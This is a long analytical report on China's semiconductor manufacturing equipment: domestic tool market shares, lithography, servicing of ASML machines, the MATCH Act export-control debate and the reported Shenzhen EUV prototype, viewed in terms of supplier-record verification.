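| Lithography | 18% | one of the two lowest | 0.2% |
| All types | 35% | 21% | – |

The two columns based on value roughly agree. China bought about 41% of the world's fab equipment in 2025, so a 10% share of world sales, nearly all of it in China, would be about a quarter of the Chinese market. By the same calculation, Chinese lithography has about 0.5% of its home market by value. The 18% must therefore be mostly cheap machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that most of it is for packaging and older chips.

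### One missing machine stops the line

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 process steps, according to China Daily, and every wafer has to go through all of them. If Chinese machines could perform all but ten of those steps, a fab still couldn't produce chips without foreign machines for the rest. Those ten steps might need only a few cheap tools, so the fab could be 99% domestic by value and still unable to make a chip. A coater track, for example, costs far less than a scanner, but a scanner can't print without one, and Bernstein ranks tracks alongside lithography as the tools where China depends most on imports.

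Purchase shares can also understate what China could do alone, because they reflect what fabs prefer to buy. AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, complained on state television in May 2026 that Chinese customers still choose foreign tools out of habit.

The rule that new capacity must use at least half domestic equipment is meant to change that habit. The government has never published it. Reuters learned of it from three people, who said that chipmakers seeking approval for new plants had to prove compliance through their procurement tenders. Officials usually reject applications that fall short but relax the requirement for advanced lines, where some domestic tools aren't available. One of the sources said the eventual aim was 100%. American Affairs suggests that the guidance is aimed mainly at older chips and may not exist in writing. If officials count machines instead of money, then at the price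 ratio calculated above, a fab could spend about two-thirds of its budget abroad and still comply.

Memory makers have gone furthest in using Chinese tools. TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) cites a Reuters report that more than half the equipment in one new memory fab may be Chinese. American Affairs states that YMTC, which makes flash memory, already has a fully domestic line. That claim is hard to believe unless it excludes lithography scanners.

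In May 2026, an earlier *China Semicap* note by Lin and colleagues forecast that the domestic share by value would reach 26% in 2026, 34% in 2027 and 43% in 2028. By October, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha, Bernstein had raised its 2028 forecast to 52%. In the May forecast, domestic sales grow by about 50% a year after 2026, to $33 billion in 2028. If they grew by 36% a year instead, the rate Bernstein expects for 2026, the share in 2028 would be 39%. Yole Group expects the share to reach 39% in 2030.

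Bernstein forecast in May that imports would hold steady at about $44 billion a year while domestic sales grew. Foreign suppliers would then know as much about China's fabs in absolute terms as they do now, and most fabs would still appear in their records. A national average can't show, however, whether someone has collected enough domestic machines in one place to equip a fab that appears in none of those records.

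### Why multi-patterning depends on etch and deposition

In self-aligned patterning, each doubling of the lines adds one deposition step and about three etch steps. The etches cut the deposited film back to the side walls of the printed ridges, remove the ridges, and transfer the pattern into the layer below. Quadruple patterning therefore needs two depositions and about six etches for each exposure. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at a Chinese broker, expect multi-patterning to increase the number of tools a fab needs and make its process more complex.

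These steps also determine the dimensions. Suppose the ridges are $w$ wide and repeat at a pitch of $P$, and the film is $t$ thick. The finished lines are $t$ wide, and the gaps between them alternate between two widths:

$$w \quad \text{and} \quad P - w - 2t$$

With 16 nm ridges at a pitch of 64 nm and a 16 nm film, every line and gap is 16 nm wide. If the deposition tool makes the film 1 nm too thick, the lines widen to 17 nm and every second gap shrinks to 14 nm, even if the scanner printed the ridges perfectly. The tool has to avoid such errors across the whole 300 mm wafer.

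Multi-patterning thus shifts work from machines that China struggles to build to machines that Naura and AMEC already sell. It is less certain that those machines are precise enough. American Affairs says Naura's tools are central to multi-patterning in China's advanced fabs, but Reuters found that its etchers were only being tested at 7 nm. Both accounts could be right if the fabs already use Naura's deposition and cleaning tools but not its etchers.

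Much of the toolmakers' experience comes from flash memory. YMTC fits more memory on each chip by stacking layers and etching deep holes through them, which depends less on fine lithography. YMTC has had to work with Chinese suppliers since the United States cut off its access to American tools in 2022. Naura now supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers, and Piotech, a deposition specialist, doubled its share of one type of deposition tool at YMTC to 30%. American Affairs expects these skills to carry over to logic chips. Some should, particularly those for keeping machines clean and reliable, but etching a deep hole is a different problem from keeping thousands of narrow lines the same width.

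### Metrology and inspection

Fabs use several kinds of measuring machine. Overlay tools measure how far marks in one layer are out of line with marks in another, and engineers use the result to correct the scanner before the next batch. Electron microscopes measure line widths. Optical inspection tools scan the wafer for differences between neighbouring chips that should be identical. Electron-beam inspection can find smaller defects but is much slower, so fabs use it on small areas.

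Engineers generally want a measuring tool to be about ten times as precise as the tolerance it checks, so to hold overlay to 2.5 nm, they would need to measure it to about 0.25 nm. Multi-patterning also gives them more layers to measure. Without good tools, they might not discover a fault until the final test, and would then have to work out which of hundreds of steps caused it.

Large chips suffer most from this. A simple model gives yield as

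$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a 1 cm² phone processor and an 8 cm² AI chip, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100. At 0.5 defects per cm², about 61% of the phone chips work but only 2% of the AI chips. Cutting the defects to 0.1 per cm² raises the yields to 90% and 45%. A fab that can't find its defects may still make phone chips, but it will waste nearly all its AI chips.

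Chinese metrology is growing from a low base. Bernstein estimates that domestic toolmakers' sales rose 63% in 2025, taking their share above 10% for the first time. The association's 25% probably includes many simpler machines. KLA's revenue in China, which grew 28% a year from 2018 to 2024 and then slipped in 2025, supports the lower estimate. Lin and colleagues attribute the dip to customers buying early, since KLA had very little local competition. Chinese fabs may therefore hold a reserve of foreign measuring tools.

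China has specialist makers such as Skyverse and Jingce, but TrendForce still lists metrology among the country's weak areas. Both the association and Bernstein combine optical and electron-beam machines in one category, so their figures don't show China's position in electron-beam inspection alone. Related machines, which write photomasks with electron beams, provide some evidence. American Affairs found no Chinese supplier with a production-proven multi-beam writer for the most advanced masks. Intel's subsidiary IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare lead that market.

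### Ion implantation

China is also weak in ion implanters, which add impurities to the silicon, but it is now gaining quickly. CSET found that Chinese firms' share of the world implanter market fell over the previous five years, then rose 2.8 percentage points in 2025, their largest gain in any type of fab tool. Bernstein estimates that domestic sales of doping equipment, the category that includes implanters, rose 86% that year. Naura recorded its first revenue from such equipment in 2025 and immediately became the second-largest Chinese supplier. A large company can evidently enter a neglected field quickly, although sales growth doesn't show whether its implanters can handle the most demanding steps.

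### "Small, fragmented, and weak"

Naura's chief was among four industry leaders who called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026. The industry is small by world standards. Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales were $11 billion in 2025, according to Bernstein, or about 9% of world spending on fab equipment. ASML alone expects sales of €43–45 billion in 2026, more than three times the $15 billion Bernstein expects for all Chinese toolmakers.

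Some parts of the industry are more fragmented than others. Naura and AMEC together make 95% of domestic dry-etch sales, and Naura makes 65% of domestic deposition sales. But Chinese suppliers are also undercutting one another. AMEC's gross margin fell to 39.2% in 2025, and ACM's fell from 50.1% to 44.4%. An analyst at the investment bank Needham mainly blames domestic price competition. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not raise their margins. Lower margins leave less money for research, though a government that wants the tools for security reasons can cover the losses.

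TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the main barrier to good yields on advanced chips. The Naura engineer who spoke to Nikkei Asia was more hopeful, saying that fabs now share data from their foreign machines. But SMIC's founder Richard Chang, in the same broadcast as Yin, was still urging fabs to try domestic tools on batches of up to 100 wafers, which suggests that many remain reluctant.

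The four leaders had a reason to stress the industry's weakness, because they were also asking for consolidation, and American Affairs expects the state's chip fund to favour large toolmakers with many products, such as Naura. Bernstein recommends shares in Naura, AMEC and Piotech, so it has a reason to stress the industry's growth.

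## Foreign parts, materials and servicing in Chinese tools

A Chinese-built scanner may still need foreign parts and foreign photoresist, and the fab that buys it will probably also own older ASML machines, which need maintenance and spares. Allied suppliers' remaining influence and access to information depend on which of these goods and services China still has to import.

### Japanese parts in the immersion scanner

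Nobody has published a parts list for the Aishengna scanner, and press accounts of its foreign content conflict. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, which summarises The Information's report, states that most components are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan. It attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at "local suppliers", which most naturally means Chinese ones, since the company is in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's survey of Chinese tool roadmaps attributes the delays to Japanese suppliers instead. It describes many critical components as Japanese imports and then states that "those local suppliers" held output to about five machines. Companies in Japan aren't local to Shanghai, so this version may be a garbled retelling of the first. A third Tom's Hardware article stated that it wasn't known which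 Japanese parts, if any, the machines contained.

Aishengna plans to build 20 scanners in 2027. If Japanese parts were the bottleneck, the Japanese government could probably prevent most of them from being built by refusing export licences. If Chinese suppliers were late, foreign governments have less influence over the pace of production, and output should rise as those suppliers improve.

The laser and the optics are the most likely imports, because Chinese substitutes for both are weak. An immersion scanner gets its 193 nm light from an argon fluoride excimer laser. Three companies hold more than 80% of the market: ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype, but it was designed for 90 nm and 65 nm tools and falls well short of what a 28 nm immersion scanner needs. A Gigaphoton laser would fit the reports of Japanese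 parts, though no source has confirmed one.

### Photoresist and coater tracks

Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, together hold 72.5% of the wider market for resists that work with 193 nm light.

A fab needs little resist. At an assumed 2 ml per coat and 34 immersion steps per wafer, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month would use about 8 tonnes a year. The Chinese firm Nata Opto-electronic has a production line that can make 50 tonnes, so volume isn't the obstacle. Nata's resist passed a customer's qualification in December 2020, but by 2024 the company had sold little of it. Every batch of resist has to produce the same line width, and a fab that switches brands has to tune its process again. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese maker, says its immersion resists cover 45 nm to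 28 nm chips and could work for 14 nm. Its chairman expects mass production of the country's most advanced resists to take another five years.

Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for coater tracks in 2022. China's Kingsemi makes tracks for 28 nm chips and is working on 14 nm. A fab can use a foreign track for years after buying it, but a fab that depends on Japanese photoresist has to keep ordering it, because photoresist usually lasts less than a year in storage.

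### Servicing the scanners China already owns

Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do so. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Export controls already limit this work. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most machines in China, but not with controlled spare parts of American origin.

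ASML still services its machines in China, so estimates of how long they would last without it are predictions. Fedasiuk and Torres's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the same interval, which it attributes to one expert, and concludes that a cut-off would significantly degrade the fleet within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would fall 12 to 18 months after a cut-off.

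ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect a slower decline. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, often through subcontractors, and those engineers would stay and could work for the fabs directly. Replacing parts would be harder. Lasers wear out, and it's unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying them if ASML couldn't service the scanner. But unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts, and Chinese fabs have been upgrading their scanners through such secondary channels for the past two years.

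A fab could therefore lose ASML's support and keep much of its expertise, but the engineers would no longer report what they saw to a company in the Netherlands.

### How a chokepoint moves from machines to parts

When a government blocks the sale of a whole machine, the buyer can try to assemble its own from foreign subsystems, such as a laser and a lens. If the government then restricts the subsystems as well, the buyer can try to make them and import only the bearings, valves and lens blanks. The buyer can also strip parts from machines it already owns, as the builders of the EUV prototype in Shenzhen reportedly did. Each step takes more engineering skill, but it also means foreign governments have to control smaller and more ordinary goods.

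AEI concedes that China could buy a restricted machine in pieces through other countries. It argues that assembling a scanner this way is much harder than buying one, so governments should control whole tools first and components in later legislation. That order makes sense for slowing China down. For verification, the difference between a machine and its parts is larger:

| Item | Sellers | Other uses | Stockpiling | What a sale suggests |
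|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner | ASML, sometimes Nikon | Almost none | Possible, but each machine is large and needs servicing | A fab and its rough capacity |
| Excimer laser for a scanner | Three main firms | Few at this power | Possible for spares, which wear out in use | A working scanner |
| Immersion photoresist | Mainly four Japanese firms | Almost none | Only for months | Current production |
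| Bearing, valve or lens blank | Many firms | Many industries | Possible for years | Very little |

Foreign parts can be harder to track than whole scanners. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, and AEI's figures imply a price of roughly $55–80 million each, so an auditor could account for every one. Suppose a Chinese scanner needs 100 foreign valves of one type, and the valve maker sells a million a year (both figures are invented). Aishengna's 20 machines would need 2,000 valves, or 0.2% of the maker's sales. The buyer could order ten years' supply through several distributors without attracting attention.

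Lasers and photoresist are more useful to a verifier than bearings because they have few sellers and few other uses, and a working fab has to keep replacing them. Foreign photoresist makers could notice a customer whose orders didn't match any declared fab. Their records would stop being useful for this once Chinese photoresist was good enough to replace imports, which could happen before China had replaced every foreign bearing. Checking Chinese component makers would then require inspections inside China.

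### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would control both machines and parts. U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, reached the House on 2 April, with a companion bill in the Senate. The House version as introduced had four main elements:

- **Sales to anywhere in China.** Exporters could not sell equipment or components that China doesn't already make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. All immersion scanners would count, whatever their performance. Existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt.
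- **Sales to particular companies.** Stricter rules would apply to advanced fabs, to all sites of Huawei, SMIC and three other chip companies, and to all Chinese toolmakers. These buyers could not obtain any item over which the United States can claim jurisdiction.
- **Servicing.** Suppliers could not service equipment at those sites, either in person or remotely. Servicing includes calibration, repairs, software updates and training.
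- **Allied alignment.** The Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products.

The rule on toolmakers would affect Aishengna most. It would cover a Japanese part if it contained any controlled American content or a microchip made with American technology. A laser with modern electronics would almost certainly be covered, but a plain bearing or a lens blank might not be. The original bill therefore already went further on components than AEI thought necessary for a first law. It would also expire after five years, well before AI Futures Project expects China to have a commercial scanner for 7 nm chips.

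The rules target whole companies because chipmakers could otherwise buy equipment for an older plant and move it to an advanced one, according to supporters quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that an amendment has since dropped cryogenic etch tools from the countrywide ban, leaving immersion scanners as its only named target. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary that opposes the measure, says the House version now gives allies 240 days, while the Senate's keeps the 150 days plus up to 90, so the maximum is about eight months in both.

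As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Dutch government and the EU's trade commissioner oppose the Act, and the Dutch prime minister planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

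Eastland also reported a significant concession. The law would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning the work outright. She doesn't say what happened to the provisions on components and Chinese toolmakers.

For verification, a licensing system could be better than either a ban or the present arrangement. Applicants would presumably have to identify the machine, its location and the work it needed, so the American government would build its own record of the fleet. This would work only if Washington approved enough applications for ASML to stay and Beijing tolerated the system. China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism". According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), China also adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts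 to comply with foreign sanctions.

### The case for tighter controls

AEI bases its case on how much the imported scanners can produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its DUV sales, so AEI estimates that they acquired about 90. Each could expose at most 2.4 million wafers a year. AEI concludes that these machines alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafers, even after allowing for the extra exposures that multi-patterning requires. This figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the scanners never stop and all work on advanced chips. Still, the scale of this capacity explains why supporters of controls worry more about ASML's machines than about five from Aishengna.

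A sales ban would come late for CXMT and YMTC, which have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Supporters therefore think restricting servicing would be more effective, since it would affect machines already in China. AEI warns that with continued servicing, those machines could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction.

Supporters of export controls argue that China would try to replace foreign tools anyway, in response to critics who say the controls speed this up. CNAS points out that Beijing has promoted domestic chipmaking for more than a decade and treats it as a strategic necessity, so new restrictions wouldn't change the goal. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar argument to a Dutch newspaper, saying that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build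 its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. His committee had already called for a ban on DUV sales to all of China.

CNAS adds that a servicing ban could slow the development of Chinese scanners. China has a limited number of experienced lithography engineers, and if ASML stopped maintaining the old machines, some of those engineers would have to keep them running instead of improving new ones. This is probably the supporters' best answer, because it explains how a ban could delay substitution even if it made China want substitution more.

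### The case that controls speed substitution

A new toolmaker needs customers who will tolerate a poor first machine. ASML improved its DUV scanners over two decades in customers' fabs. A Chinese competitor would normally struggle to get the same chance, because a weaker scanner raises the cost of every chip, but export controls give Chinese fabs a reason to buy one anyway. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling (*China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*) that American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". She said Chinese fabs already doubt that they can rely on Dutch machines, and that when they consider a domestic scanner, their choice "may be this or nothing".

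Critics also expect a servicing ban to transfer knowledge. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks ASML's unserviced machines would probably go to Aishengna, which could take them apart, mine their data and hire ASML's local staff. This counters the CNAS argument, because a ban that created more maintenance work for Chinese engineers would also release people whom ASML had trained.

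Lost sales could also weaken the foreign firms. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or €9 billion, to come from China, and those sales help pay for the research that keeps it ahead. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the MATCH Act would accelerate Chinese competition (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but van der Lugt reaches it too, and the argument doesn't depend on ASML's motives.

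These critics worry mainly about revenue and competition, but faster substitution would also make a treaty verifier lose the supplier records sooner. The verifier might still be able to detect a fab from its photoresist orders for a few years after its last foreign scanner arrived.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of domestic sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Critics of the export controls can attribute this rise to the controls, while supporters can attribute it to an industrial policy that began before them. Foreign sales to China also grew for part of this period. CNAS reports that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of that was probably stockpiling, so it doesn't show that Chinese fabs were content to remain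 dependent on foreign tools.

Comparing types of tool is more informative, because the restrictions affected them differently. YMTC turned to Chinese suppliers after losing access to American tools, while advanced logic fabs kept buying the Lam Research etchers still legally available to them. Both cases support the critics, because fabs switched only when they had to. The other side can point to EUV, where China still has no scanner in production after seven years of Dutch refusals. Controls seem to speed substitution most where Chinese companies already have a usable product.

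Immersion lithography falls between these cases, and its history is ambiguous. SMEE's efforts began long before the recent controls, which fits the CNAS view that China would have tried even without them. But Yuliangsheng and Aishengna, which moved faster, date from the years when the controls were tightening. The dates of any purchase commitments from SMIC and CXMT would help show whether the threat of losing ASML as a supplier persuaded them to support the new scanner.

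Refusing most servicing licences would be a harsher test. If supporters are right, many ASML scanners in China should be idle or producing poor yields within about 18 months, and Aishengna should miss its target of 20 machines as engineers and Japanese parts run short. If critics are right, the older fleet should decline slowly while Aishengna hires former ASML staff, acquires used scanners and wins orders from fabs that had hesitated. Aishengna's deliveries alone wouldn't show which side is right, because the 2027 target existed before the bill passed.

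Both sides could also be right about different periods. To use invented figures, suppose a ban halved China's output of advanced chips for four years but brought forward its first fully domestic 7 nm line from 2035 to 2032. Supporters could point to two years' worth of chips that China never made, but governments hoping to use supplier records in a treaty would have three fewer years to agree on one.

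## The EUV prototype reported in Shenzhen

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that Chinese engineers have built a prototype of one in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A working Chinese scanner would free the country's fabs from most of the multi-patterning they now depend on, and ASML would have no sales or service records for it. But the prototype had not made a working chip when the story appeared that December, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from two anonymous people.

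### What Reuters reported

The team finished the machine in early 2025 and was still testing it at the end of the year. An ASML EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. After failing to match that size, the Chinese engineers built a machine many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light, and the two people called it crude compared with ASML's machines but good enough for testing.

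Former ASML engineers, including some recently retired ones born in China, reverse-engineered the company's technology. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus.

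The project strips parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state institute, made the prototype operational by getting the EUV light into the machine's optical system. The optics are still the weakest point and need a lot of work.

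The government runs the project, while Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. Officials want working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One of them said the eventual aim is to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines. The prototype contains parts from ASML, Nikon and Canon, so it is far from meeting that aim.

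### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Unnamed people | Records |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype exists, produces EUV light and has made no chips | Two | None |
| Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering | Two | None that place anyone in Shenzhen |
| Recruits worked under false names | Two, separately | None |
| Huawei coordinates the wider effort | Three | A Huawei patent application on EUV illumination |
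| The Changchun institute got the light into the optics | One | The institute's recruitment notice for lithography researchers |
| Parts came from older ASML machines | Two | Auction listings for older ASML tools, with no link to the project |
| The project uses restricted Nikon and Canon parts | Two | None |
| The official target is 2028 | Two | None |
| China offers large bonuses to chip experts from abroad | – | Government policy documents |

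No published record shows that the machine exists. Reuters cites no photograph, internal document or technical specification. Most of the other claims also appear to come from the same two people, so the amount of detail is weaker confirmation than it seems. A "prototype" could also be much less than a scanner, and it's unclear whether this one has a working wafer stage or has ever printed a pattern.

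The account is probably right in outline, though. Two people separately described the false identities, and two current ASML employees said Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. The account also includes failed attempts, salvaged parts and doubts about the 2028 target, which a source who wanted to exaggerate Chinese progress would have had little reason to mention. But a source who wanted tighter export controls might have mentioned the salvaged parts, because they suggest that parts get past the existing controls.

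The public records mostly show that China is working on EUV somewhere. Reuters names one recruit, Lin Nan, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Asia Times found no public sign that Lin moved to Shenzhen or works with Huawei. It describes him as a scientist in ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021, whereas Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology. Huawei's patent application, which has a 2021 number, covers a way to even out EUV illumination. DIGITIMES's *Huawei confirms breakthrough in EUV lithography process optimization* cautioned that it was hard to judge from the application whether Huawei could build a whole machine.

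A similar story had circulated nine months before the Reuters article. On 7 and 8 March 2025, according to All About Industries, two X users posted the same photo, supposedly of a measuring instrument from a Huawei EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen. One expected test production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. Chinese media added that the Changchun institute was responsible for the optics. The rumour matches the Reuters article on the region, the date, Huawei's role and the supplier of the optics. They may describe the same project, or the rumour may have influenced what Reuters' sources believed. If the machine had still made no chips by December, the rumour's schedule was wrong.

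China's official reaction doesn't establish whether the report is true. Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed. Such claims are also becoming harder for outsiders to check. American Affairs reports that in 2024 the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. The commerce ministry has since added TechInsights, which examined SMIC's N+3 process, to its unreliable entity list.

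### Later reports and Richard Yu's remarks

Many outlets have since covered the prototype, but mostly by retelling the same Reuters article, so the number of reports doesn't strengthen the evidence. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) retold it accurately, but others changed details. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* described a plan for Chinese chipmakers to use EUV from 2028, whereas the target was to produce working chips on one prototype. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, wrote that the parts often came from auctions in China, although Reuters had found only that such auctions sold older ASML tools.

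The main addition came in October 2026, when Huawei posted a summary on X of remarks that Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, had made to international journalists a week earlier, on 29 September. According to *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Yu said that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on DUV to make advanced chips. He gave no timetable and said nothing about progress. His remarks confirm that China has an EUV programme, which the patents and job notices had already made clear, but they don't confirm the report of a machine in Shenzhen.

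Yu's remarks also changed as news outlets repeated them. 聯合新聞網's *華為余承東證實 大陸正研發EUV曝光機*, a Taiwanese report based on a Chinese one, says that China's DUV scanners are already entirely domestic. Lianhe Zaobao's account doesn't include that claim, and SMIC's fabs use many ASML scanners.

### The search for a missing ASML machine

Reports that engineers in Shenzhen are taking apart EUV components raise the question of how they got them. In the spring of 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that a complete EUV scanner might have reached China. *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how the company tried to prove that none had.

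ASML circulated a document in Washington that accounted for all its EUV machines, with 314 in operation, 26 decommissioned and none in China. ASML added that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers can't move one without its help. American officials were not satisfied and claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped EUV transport equipment and components to China, but refused to show it. ASML denied ever shipping anything specially designed for an EUV machine. The Dutch trade minister said his government had not acted on the allegations.

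ASML's count of its EUV scanners was close to a trial of supplier-based verification under favourable conditions, because ASML has built only a few hundred of these machines and can monitor them remotely. The count is strong evidence that no complete ASML scanner is missing, but it can't rule out a Chinese scanner built partly from ASML components. The 26 decommissioned machines would be a sensible place to look for missing parts, and the published figures don't show what happened to their components. Lutnick's concern doesn't independently support the Reuters account. His officials wouldn't say whether they had seen evidence of an EUV system in China, and the Reuters article may have prompted his questions.

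### From EUV light to working chips

Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its light source had enough power, ran reliably and didn't cause too much contamination. A scanner then has to turn that light into accurate patterns.

**Mirrors.** An EUV mirror carries up to 100 thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Zeiss takes months to produce one. A common rule in optics is that an image stays sharp if the average (root-mean-square) error in the light wave is below one-fourteenth of the wavelength. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because the light travels the extra distance on the way in and again on the way out. If six mirrors form the image and their errors are independent, each can have an error of no more than

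$$\frac{13.5}{14 \times 2 \times \sqrt{6}} \approx 0.2 \text{ nm}$$

That is about the size of a silicon atom, across a mirror tens of centimetres wide.

The coatings matter too, because even good EUV mirrors absorb about 30% of the light. If the light reflects 11 times between source and wafer, including once off the mask, only 2% arrives. With coatings that reflect 65% instead of 70%, less than half as much would reach the wafer. Poor mirrors slow the machine down as well as blurring the pattern.

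The stages that carry the mask and wafer have to move in the same vacuum as the mirrors. Engineers therefore can't float the stages on air or hold the wafer down by suction, as older scanners commonly do, and there is almost no gas to carry heat away. A 300 mm silicon wafer that warms by a hundredth of a degree expands by nearly 8 nm, while a good EUV scanner aligns one layer with another to within about 1 nm. The machine can correct for uniform expansion, but only if it measures or predicts the heating accurately.

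EUV masks also have to reflect light, so they need the same kind of layered coating as the mirrors. A bump beneath the coating that raises it by 3.4 nm shifts the light reflected there by half a wavelength, which can print a fault in every chip made with that mask. A fab therefore needs nearly perfect mask blanks, tools that can find buried defects, and electron-beam writers of a kind that no Chinese supplier has yet proven in production.

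**Resist.** Each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon. For the same dose of energy, the resist therefore receives about one-fourteenth as many photons, and the relative random variation in their number is almost four times as large. As a result, some lines are ragged or broken. Chinese suppliers, who have barely entered the market for immersion resist, would need an EUV resist that limits these defects.

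Like the Aishengna machine, an EUV scanner would have to match the overlay of the fab's existing scanners, and it would have to keep running. Nobody has published the prototype's speed, so the figures for it here are invented. Suppose it exposed 5 wafers an hour, worked 30% of the time, and printed only the four finest wiring layers of each wafer. It could handle about 270 wafers a month. An ASML scanner printing the same four layers at 230 wafers an hour, 90% of the time, could handle about 38,000. China could therefore produce a working EUV chip and still be unable to supply a fab.

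### How long it took ASML

heise online gives dates for ASML's prototype, its first outside installations and the first commercial processes. The 2012 date comes from Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The last column of the table shows when China would reach commercial production if the Shenzhen prototype had been at each step in 2025 and China then moved at ASML's pace.

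| Year | Step at ASML | Commercial production in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype | 2042–2043 |
| 2006 | First installations at research partners such as imec | 2037–2038 |
| 2012 | NXE:3100 scanners exposing wafers | 2031–2032 |
| 2018–2019 | First commercial EUV processes, at Samsung and TSMC | – |

The prototype most likely falls somewhere between the first two rows. In 2006, ASML's machines were good enough for outside researchers to use, and nothing suggests that China has built one that could leave its own laboratory. If China moved at ASML's pace, it would reach commercial production around 2040. The range is wide because little is known about the prototype, and one credible report that it was printing aligned layers would shift the estimate by several years.

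China has good reasons to expect to develop EUV faster than ASML did. Koch pointed out that commercial EUV already exists, so China's engineers can copy known solutions, as they can with immersion scanners. They can also skip some approaches that ASML tried and dropped. ASML's 2007 demonstration machines, for example, made the light with electrical discharges, but its later production scanners used lasers. Former ASML staff will remember other approaches that failed. Money is also less of a constraint, because Beijing can fund years of work without any sales, whereas ASML almost ran out of money while developing EUV, according to heise online.

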